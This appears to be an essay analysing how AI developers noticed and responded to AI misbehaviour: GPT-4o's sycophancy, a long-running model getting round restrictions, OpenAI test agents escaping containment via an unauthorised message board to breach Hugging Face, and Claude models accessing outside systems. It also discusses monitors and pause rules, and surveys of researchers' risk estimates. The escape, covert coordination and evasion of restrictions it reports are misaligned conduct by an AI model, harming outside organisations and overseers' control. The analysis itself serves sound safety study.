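On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains why the company released the update.

By that account, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small share of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried the model before release said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the model because of the positive results and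 later called this the wrong decision.

Some practitioners therefore did notice a problem, but they described it as a change in tone. That sounds like a matter of taste, which a manager could reasonably let users' preferences settle. If a tester had called it sycophancy, the team would have had something to measure and a reason to distrust users' approval, since people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, which OpenAI thinks weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The team then treated user approval, which had helped shape the model, as evidence that the model was good. The data scientist made a similar mistake by checking the altered ages with a test that used the same altered ages.

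How poor the decision was depends on how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, which OpenAI did not report. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of faulty updates and 30 percent of sound ones. The chance that an update is faulty, given their unease, is then

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30) ≈ 0.12

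A 12 percent chance would justify spending a few more days asking testers what bothered them, but not abandoning the update. OpenAI described its choice as either releasing the update or withholding it because of subjective impressions, which omits the option of a short delay.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a model's release, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. The new tests make sycophancy easier to catch, but testers will still have only a vague impression of the next unfamiliar fault.

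### A pause during internal use

A year later, OpenAI responded quite differently to another surprise. Its post of 20 July 2026, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, describes a model designed to work on hard problems for very long periods. Staff were using the model internally, under monitoring, when it began to get round restrictions to finish its tasks. Release tests had not captured this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

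OpenAI staff turned the failures they had seen into new tests. They trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because a series of steps may be unacceptable even when each step looks harmless. They then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor, and restored limited access only after this test.

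This pause is evidence against the idea that practitioners simply become dulled to new risks. Staff saw unfamiliar behaviour, recognised that their tests did not cover it and stopped using a useful tool while they worked on the problem. Their experience probably helped, as Kuhn would have predicted, because earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction and people who knew those models clearly expected the new one to do the same.

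The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which published the post on the day it found signs that its agents had been involved in a far more serious incident. OpenAI does not say how much misbehaviour staff saw before they paused access, or how long they took to decide. It does say that its first safeguards were deliberately cautious and that it has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often. In signal detection terms, that may raise the criterion. The change is sensible if someone keeps checking what the monitor misses, but counting only complaints about interruptions would make it risky.

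### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that reconstructs what its staff had seen beforehand and how they responded.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
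|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | A team observed it, but its significance did not reach the leaders of the July response |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage of a shared software service, then signs that someone had taken control of it | Responders treated it as a security compromise and took the service offline |
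| 7 July | A rebuilt service with the known weaknesses blocked | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that an attacker had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Responders began stopping the tests within six hours |

The first public accounts described a failure to notice. After an OpenAI talk in early August, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reported that staff had not noticed the agents' behaviour for weeks. The technical report shows that one team saw some of it in late May, about two weeks after the first message appeared. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* then reported that OpenAI "knew" in late May. That wording makes the company sound like a single observer,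 but the people who had seen the behaviour were not the ones who later had to respond to it.

On 27 June, responders noticed the activity and traced it correctly. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. One plausible reason is that the test was designed to find out whether models could attack software, so staff may have taken the attack as a sign that the test was working. If so, their response was what Chinn and Brewer call reinterpretation.

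The work of 5 and 6 July was fairly thorough as a response to a security compromise. Staff preserved the affected service's storage, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's developer about the flaw. These steps address the questions a security team asks about an intruder, such as how it got in and whether it still has access. If the intruder is a model under test, someone also needs to ask why it behaved this way and whether it would try another route. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the report, that it had not yet understood what the events meant for containment and alignment.

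Rebuilding the service had the side effect of clearing the message board, which removed the most visible symptom before anyone had dealt with the behaviour behind it. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed. When Google restarted PaLM, the loss would have shown whether the problem had returned. OpenAI had no equally direct sign of renewed misbehaviour, because it did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests.

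Even on 17 July, OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. It did not find signs that its own agents were involved until 20 July, after a new alert led staff to investigate and the two companies compared evidence.

### Rules for stopping a test

OpenAI concluded that AI agents can behave in new ways that don't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. It is therefore adding a procedure for misalignment to its incident response plan. The procedure will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. Unauthorised coordination between agents is now a listed trigger, so the activity the team saw in May would have its own category.

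OpenAI's monitors now check the models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. The company has also shifted the burden of proof for the most severe alerts. It expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within a further 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A simple calculation shows when such a rule is reasonable. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, M the cost of ignoring a real one and C the cost of a needless pause. Pausing has the lower expected cost when

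p > C / (C + M)

If a missed incident is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, staff should pause whenever the probability of an incident exceeds 1 percent. Few people can estimate such small probabilities under pressure at night. OpenAI's rule, which sets a low criterion in signal detection terms, means they do not have to try.

The rule might not have stopped the test on 27 June. The responders already knew that the activity was real but apparently did not recognise how much it mattered. If they had regarded it as normal for a hacking test, they might have cleared the alert as a false positive well within 30 minutes. The new list of triggers should help, because staff will know in advance that this kind of behaviour counts as one.

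Frequent false alarms could also weaken the rule over time. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed had learned to ignore alerts that were nearly always wrong. OpenAI's responders would have an extra incentive to clear an alert if a pause held up a colleague's experiment. OpenAI could check for this by having someone outside the team re-examine a sample of cleared alerts.

### "Misconfiguration" and "warning shot"

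Anthropic says that it reviewed its own cybersecurity tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure of its breach. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, staff began reading test transcripts on 23 July, suspended the tests that day and had identified three similar incidents by 24 July. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems.

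The earliest incident dated from April. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic had the transcripts all along, but seems to have had no reason to search them for such incidents. The contrast between three months and two days resembles a finding of the room-recognition study, in which many practitioners discussed hidden faults only after an interviewer prompted them.

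Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the models' internet access to a "misconfiguration" in a third party's test environment. Meta gave a similar explanation for an incident with one of its models. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that both companies said the same contractor, Irregular, was responsible for the set-up. Irregular said it had resolved the issues and was developing new standards for safe testing.

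The label already appears in a public database. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) classes the incidents as a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. A researcher who later uses the database to count incidents by cause could record the company's explanation as the cause.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, an OpenAI employee had already used the phrase in public when he said he hoped the company would do much better in future.

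The two labels partly reflect a difference in the facts, since OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet, while the other companies' models had access because of a set-up mistake. The labels also suggest different remedies. An engineer can correct a misconfiguration and close the case, whereas a warning shot calls for wider changes without identifying a cause or a point at which the company has done enough. Calling an incident a warning shot can also serve a company's interests by shifting attention from its own decisions to an industry-wide danger. OpenAI's post discusses the company's own failures in some detail, but it also stresses that other developers' models will soon have similar capabilities.

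"Misconfiguration" explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not why it attacked them. The label also does not fit a case mentioned in Anthropic's post of 31 August, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not revealed "misalignment of this severity". It has since added tests, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The company had first blamed misconfiguration for the model's behaviour, and it now uses misconfiguration to test the model. The change of label came with a visible change in practice, although the new evidence may have caused both.

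ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also set new rules for outside testers, changed its containment and monitoring, and temporarily moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

### Whether staff had come to accept the warnings

In 2025, months before these incidents, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that AI companies were normalising deviance, a term from Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, criticises companies for letting language models take consequential actions even though their output is unreliable. He argues that companies relax their checks because usually nothing goes wrong, that temporary shortcuts then become standard, and that competition encourages this. He thinks companies mistake the absence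 of a successful attack for good security. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who recommended the essay on his weblog, had long wondered whether anyone would care before an attack caused real economic harm.

Rehberger wrote mainly about commercial products and attackers who hide instructions in text that a model reads, but his argument fits some of what is known about OpenAI. The Decoder cites an anonymous employee who told *TIME* that models had broken out of their test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. It also cites Reuters reports of earlier warning signs. If escapes had become familiar, the on-call staff of 27 June could have seen this one as routine.

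But normalisation is gradual, and the leaders of the July response can hardly have got used to a message board whose significance they had not grasped. Responders took the service offline on 5 July, the day they discovered the compromise. A team that tries to patch every escape is also not accepting escapes, though it may stop asking why they keep happening. Establishing normalisation would require a record of earlier escapes showing that OpenAI once stopped tests for behaviour it later let pass, and OpenAI has not published one.

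Divided responsibility better explains why information was lost. A team saw the behaviour in May, on-call responders identified the message board in June, and eight days later the leaders of another response did not know it existed or why it mattered. The misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta also involved two organisations, and each could have assumed the other was watching. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, so it could no longer use that assumption as an excuse. But divided responsibility doesn't explain the advice of 27 June, because the responders who gave it had already connected the alert with the agents.

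Most of the evidence about the early signals comes from OpenAI. The company asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, not the decisions of May, June and early July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Regulators may not examine those decisions either. The Next Web points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, while the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal one that OpenAI never released.

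### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how each had ended. Those who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

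Knowing the outcome also affects how experts judge other professionals. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. Some read that the injury was temporary, and others read the same case with a permanent injury. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one.

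Readers of OpenAI's report similarly can't calculate a false-alarm rate or tell whether the responders had a reasonable criterion for acting on alerts. The table above lists the signals that turned out to matter but omits every alert that staff correctly dismissed in the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* accurately reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, but those signs are much easier to spot in a short article than they would have been among a summer's alerts.

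OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge the early decisions. In its technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which admits a fault rather than just a missed opportunity.

The new safeguards may also seem more effective in hindsight than they are. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. An earlier alert would not have guaranteed that anyone intervened, since the people who investigated the alert of 27 June let the test continue.

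Some of the criticism still holds despite these objections. By the end of 27 June the responders had more evidence than an ambiguous alarm, because they had traced the activity to agents using an unauthorised channel. They did not need to foresee the breach to ask an alignment researcher about this. The anaesthetists' results are a reason to judge the decision without considering what happened in July. Even by that standard, asking for a second opinion would have taken little effort.

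### Release pressure and workload

In April 2025, TechBriefly (2025) relayed complaints from unnamed sources that OpenAI was allowing less than a week to test its model o3. The sources said they had been given six months to test GPT-4, and that testers found some of that model's worrying capabilities only after two months. A person testing o3 called the change "reckless". The article appeared eleven days before the GPT-4o update and concerns a different model, so it cannot explain that release, but it suggests that some testers already felt short of time.

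According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's training procedures told Reuters in 2026 that the company often ran several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The tests ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. An OpenAI spokesperson said the reports contained several inaccuracies but gave no examples. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the companies were moving too fast to do things well. She knows OpenAI but was not there when it made these decisions.

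Workload is a more plausible explanation for the advice of 27 June than a release deadline, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model that mainly drove the breach. An overstretched engineer may recognise a strange event and still choose the response that requires the least further work. More staff or fewer simultaneous tests would help with that, but retraining people to notice anomalies would not.

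After the breach, OpenAI accepted substantial delays. It stopped all training of the internal model on 25 July and later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. By then, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had demanded that it preserve documents. These later pauses are therefore weaker evidence of staff's own vigilance than the earlier decision to withdraw the long-running model, which OpenAI made before the breach became public.

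## Surveys of how AI researchers judge novel risks

Incident reports describe how a few people responded to particular events, while surveys can cover thousands of researchers and dangers that have not yet occurred. Surveys can show how much trained people worry, but it is harder to tell from them whether training is the reason. What people say they believe may also differ from what they do when an alert arrives.

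### Estimates of extreme outcomes

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of the longest-running survey of this kind, which began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the project wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent responded, and 1,580 people remained after the project removed those it had invited by mistake.

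Researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because a minority gave very high estimates. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

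The median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 in about a year. Opinion probably moved less than that, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest shift can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose by only about two points, from 16.2 percent. The response rate also fell from 15 to 10 percent, so the two rounds may have attracted different people. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that in both 2016 and 2022 the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance to a long-run outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

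Critics have suggested that worried researchers are more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds with details of the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants, and 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Only about 10 percent reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little had the same 5 percent median as everyone else. Enthusiasts for the topic therefore can't have produced the median, though they may have raised the mean.

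In the 2024 round, 72 percent of researchers wanted more or much more research on AI safety. But they disagreed about which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34 percent choosing a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one.

These answers are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that training makes people dismiss new risks. Training could still make people somewhat more dismissive, because the survey cannot show how the same people would have answered without it.

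### Familiar dangers and unfamiliar ones

Researchers could take AI risk seriously in general and still neglect its less familiar forms, and the 2024 survey gives some sign of this. Portfolio reports that 83 percent of respondents considered the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a cause for substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figure was 77 percent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

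Researchers worried most about dangers with clear precedents. This could be because training teaches people to recognise known problems and overlook others, or because researchers simply judge that deepfakes are more likely than a runaway machine. Untrained people might rank the dangers in the same order. Less familiar dangers also caused concern. In 2023, AI Impacts found that for each of eleven scenarios, at least a third of respondents had substantial or extreme concern.

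*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts from several countries rated each of 24 risks. The five they expected to cause the most severe harm within five years were dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. These include both new and old dangers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of human extinction.

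Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Portfolio cites another survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about their main concern, and only 3 percent named existential risk. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still name misinformation first. But the contrast suggests that many researchers hold a view on extreme risk without giving it much attention.

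The newest figures come from a poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews, an online publication, ran in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 percent found it somewhat plausible, and about 8 percent found it not at all plausible. Most respondents still saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. The sample is small, but the answers resemble those in the larger surveys.

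### Experts and the public

Portfolio reports that in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The question combines benefits and harms, so it doesn't measure whether the experts worry less about any particular danger. An expert who expects AI to cure diseases may answer "positive" and also fear a catastrophe. Of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones from machines that could outperform people at every task, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

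The public seems to expect worse results from AI than experts do, despite expecting less powerful AI. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, another study that Portfolio describes, the public predicted less progress than experts did in 71 percent of forecasts. Experts thought generative AI might assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10 percent. However, the two studies asked different people.

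No one has asked comparable groups the same question about extinction. Public First polled over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico in September 2026. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that an average of 12 percent agreed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while between 22 and 33 percent in each country thought the risk very low or nonexistent. Others called it moderate or substantial. These answers are hard to compare with those from AI Impacts, which asked researchers for percentages, because one person may call a 2 percent risk "moderate" and another may use the word for a 30 percent risk.

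*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer on wording but has a less suitable sample. It put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to people attending a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The paper suggests that much of the difference comes from who chose to attend, and it also points to changes in the question and the time between the two surveys, so the difference is not good evidence that technical training reduces worry.

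### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people who had published at least one paper or worked in machine learning for at least a year after graduating. Most were authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 100 were doctoral students and about 20 were Field's LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. About one in ten of those emailed took part (111 people).

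Participants rated their familiarity with eight technical terms. They also rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table covers six of the statements, showing the share of participants who agreed with each and the average rating in each professional group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
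| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
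| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Some of these opinions tended to go together. People who expected AIs to remain tools were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work, a view Field calls "AI as a controllable tool". Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, which Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The analysis counted correlations as weak as 0.25, so many participants must hold some opinions from each cluster, and the names describe two ends of a range better than two separate groups.

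The paper's most quotable result is the last row, which is 78 percent in the abstract and 77 percent in the main text. It is a weak measure of worry, because a researcher can believe that colleagues ought to think about catastrophe and also that some people exaggerate it. Since 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, at least a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both statements if the same people answered both.

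Field also found that the least concerned participants tended to know the least about AI safety. Field asked participants how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21 percent knew it fairly well or better. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

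Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a modest negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, with each accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Some participants also accepted the idea without knowing the term. Half agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, well over twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence".

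### Why the unworried know fewer safety terms

Ordinary training may leave these concepts out. Field took the four machine learning terms from Stanford courses and the four safety terms from reviews of safety research, so people with ordinary training would know the first set better. None of the academics were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method, while 70 percent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. Field favours this explanation and suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

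Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts to test whether learning about arguments about AI risk makes people more concerned. Three were warnings about technology, including an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI misuse that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to establish an effect. Only 87 people completed this part, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Each reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment also can't show what a semester's course would do.

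Earlier interviews suggest that hearing the arguments for existential risk often does not persuade AI experts. According to Field, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 of them in 2022, presented the standard arguments and asked for their views. Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews and based the survey's statements on them. The objections included that human-level AI is too far off, that AIs will be tools without drives of their own, and that people can always switch them off. The interviewees were responding to arguments they had heard, so lack of exposure does not explain their disagreement. It is not clear from Field's account how many of them raised each objection.

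Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical texts by other machine learning researchers to philosophical ones. Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field cites, distinguishes an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, from a philosophical approach, which uses thought experiments about very advanced ones. Years of work with measurable results could train researchers to distrust the philosophical approach. They would then understand a warning but still regard it as the wrong kind of evidence. Some of Field's respondents raised objections of this kind. One complained that the text extrapolated naively from a graph, and that trends cannot be used to predict the future.

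Low concern may also be the reason some people don't know AI safety terms. A person who is sure that AIs will remain tools has little reason to read about why an off switch might fail. Teaching that person the terms would then raise test scores without raising concern, which fits the weak effect of Field's texts.

The worried may likewise have sought out the subject, and this could account for much of Field's correlation. People who apply for a fellowship in AI safety usually care about it already, and the programme then teaches them the terms. A rough calculation shows how few such people it would take. The percentages Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers. These eight were about 1.4 standard deviations less inclined than the others to call catastrophic risks overstated. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with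 instrumental convergence, and that familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion. The correlation across all 86 would still be

−(8/86) × (78/86) × 1.4 × 1.5 ≈ −0.18

That is most of the −0.23 Field observed. The 1.5 is a guess, but the sample is small enough that a few fellows could change the result a lot.

The 2023 survey by AI Impacts adds to the doubt, since people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. The two results could both be right, because having thought about the subject is different from knowing its vocabulary, and a median can hide moderate differences when people answer in round numbers. But Field's conclusion that unfamiliarity explains scepticism goes further than either survey supports. The three explanations may all be partly true, and to separate them researchers would need to follow the same people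 from before they encountered the concepts.

### Experience and workplace

A breakdown by years in the field would come closest to measuring the effect of training, but selection would make it hard to interpret. Older researchers also trained when human-level AI seemed remote, so their opinions may reflect their generation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) raises the further concern that senior experts are busier and so less likely to respond.

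Field's paper compares professions. Academics had the most experience, with a median of about five years, but people in industry were slightly more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. This is consistent with technical training dulling concern, but also with safety researchers having spent their time reading about other subjects.

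In the 2023 round, AI Impacts found that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was at least 5 percent in both industry and academia. Other differences had no obvious link to professional training. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave higher median estimates, and women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Comparisons between subfields or levels of seniority could pick up such differences if the groups also differed in where their members came from.

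Well-trained people divide most clearly by where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. No system had yet improved itself recursively, so this was a wholly new kind of risk. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

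The company researchers were more alarmed, perhaps because they saw newer systems, though one might expect them to be calmer if immersion in the work dulled people to new risks. But the companies may also attract people who already expect AI to become extremely powerful, and their employees benefit financially when others believe it. Field and colleagues conducted too few interviews to separate these influences and do not claim to have done so.

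### Alarm among insiders

In July 2026, researchers and executives at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other firms signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reported over 1,250 signatures and described the letter as begging the US government to slow development down. In the passages it quotes, the signatories are more cautious, warning that society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to control the pace of progress.

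The letter is good evidence that people with technical training and industry jobs can still be alarmed, but it can't show how common alarm is. Nobody knows how many people saw the letter and could have signed it, so 1,250 signatures might represent one eligible employee in ten or one in a hundred. People who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, missed it, disliked its wording or worried about their careers. Some people may have signed partly because their colleagues had.

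The signatories had different concerns. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, wrote of "unprecedented social and safety risks". Kim Stachenfeld of Google stressed the importance of understanding the consequences of a technology used on a massive scale. Someone could sign for either reason and still think extinction very unlikely.

Individual warnings are even less representative. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Hubinger works on aligning AI systems with human values, and the researchers who do this work are the most likely to have entered the field because of such concerns. Coxon had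 worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and could describe the opinions he encountered there, but his statement doesn't measure how common they were.

### Worry and accuracy

Even if a perfect survey found that trained researchers worried less than everyone else about new risks, that would not show they were less sensitive to those risks, because they might be right to worry less. Nobody can score their answers as hits or false alarms until the outcome is known.

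Some sceptics give reasons that draw on their training. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, says that making a deadly virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that a single error makes the whole process fail. Here expertise reduces worry by supplying relevant facts that a layperson may not know, such as how often this kind of laboratory work fails.

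Knowing the obstacles is only a limited reason for calm. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied to this kind of objection that a much more capable system could trick people into doing the laboratory work. The question then becomes what such a system could persuade people to do, which a microbiologist has no special training to judge. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that the predictions of doom are not. That is a fair demand to make of anyone who wants others to accept a forecast, but it does not make the risk small, because a danger can be real before anyone has found a way to test for it.

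Humanity's survival this century would be only weak evidence about which researchers had estimated the risk of extinction well. Suppose one researcher gives extinction this century a 2 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. The first therefore gives survival a 98 percent chance and the second gives it 80 percent, so survival would favour the first researcher's estimate by only about 1.2 to 1.

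Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check because the results are known within months. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. AI experts were more accurate than both the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events). But the experts still expected slower progress than occurred, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters do not always expect slower progress than experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that began in April 2026. Asked when AI would succeed at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037.

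The experts predicted progress more accurately than the public, which is some evidence that knowing the field improves judgement about it. It is uncertain how far this advantage extends to judging danger. Predicting when a model will complete a programming task requires a sense of technical trends, while predicting a catastrophe also requires judging how people will use the model and whether safeguards will hold. The experts' error is still relevant to risk because, if dangerous capabilities also arrive earlier than researchers expect, there will be less time to prepare, and risk estimates that assume slower progress may be too low.

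## What professional training changes over the years

Selection alone can make a profession seem to change its members. Suppose 40 of 100 new doctoral students worry about a certain risk, and half of those 40 leave within five years while everyone else stays. The share who worry falls from 40 to 25 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. The sociologist Erin Cech avoided this problem by asking the same engineering students the same questions over several years. She measured what they cared about but did not test how well they spotted faults.

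### Engineering students from entry to first job

In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech (2010) followed 245 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 and stayed in them. The students attended MIT, the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, the women's college Smith, and Olin, which teaches only engineering. Each year for four years, they took an online survey with separate questions about what matters for a successful career and what mattered to them personally.

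| Question | Topic | First year | Third or fourth year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important to a successful career? | Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
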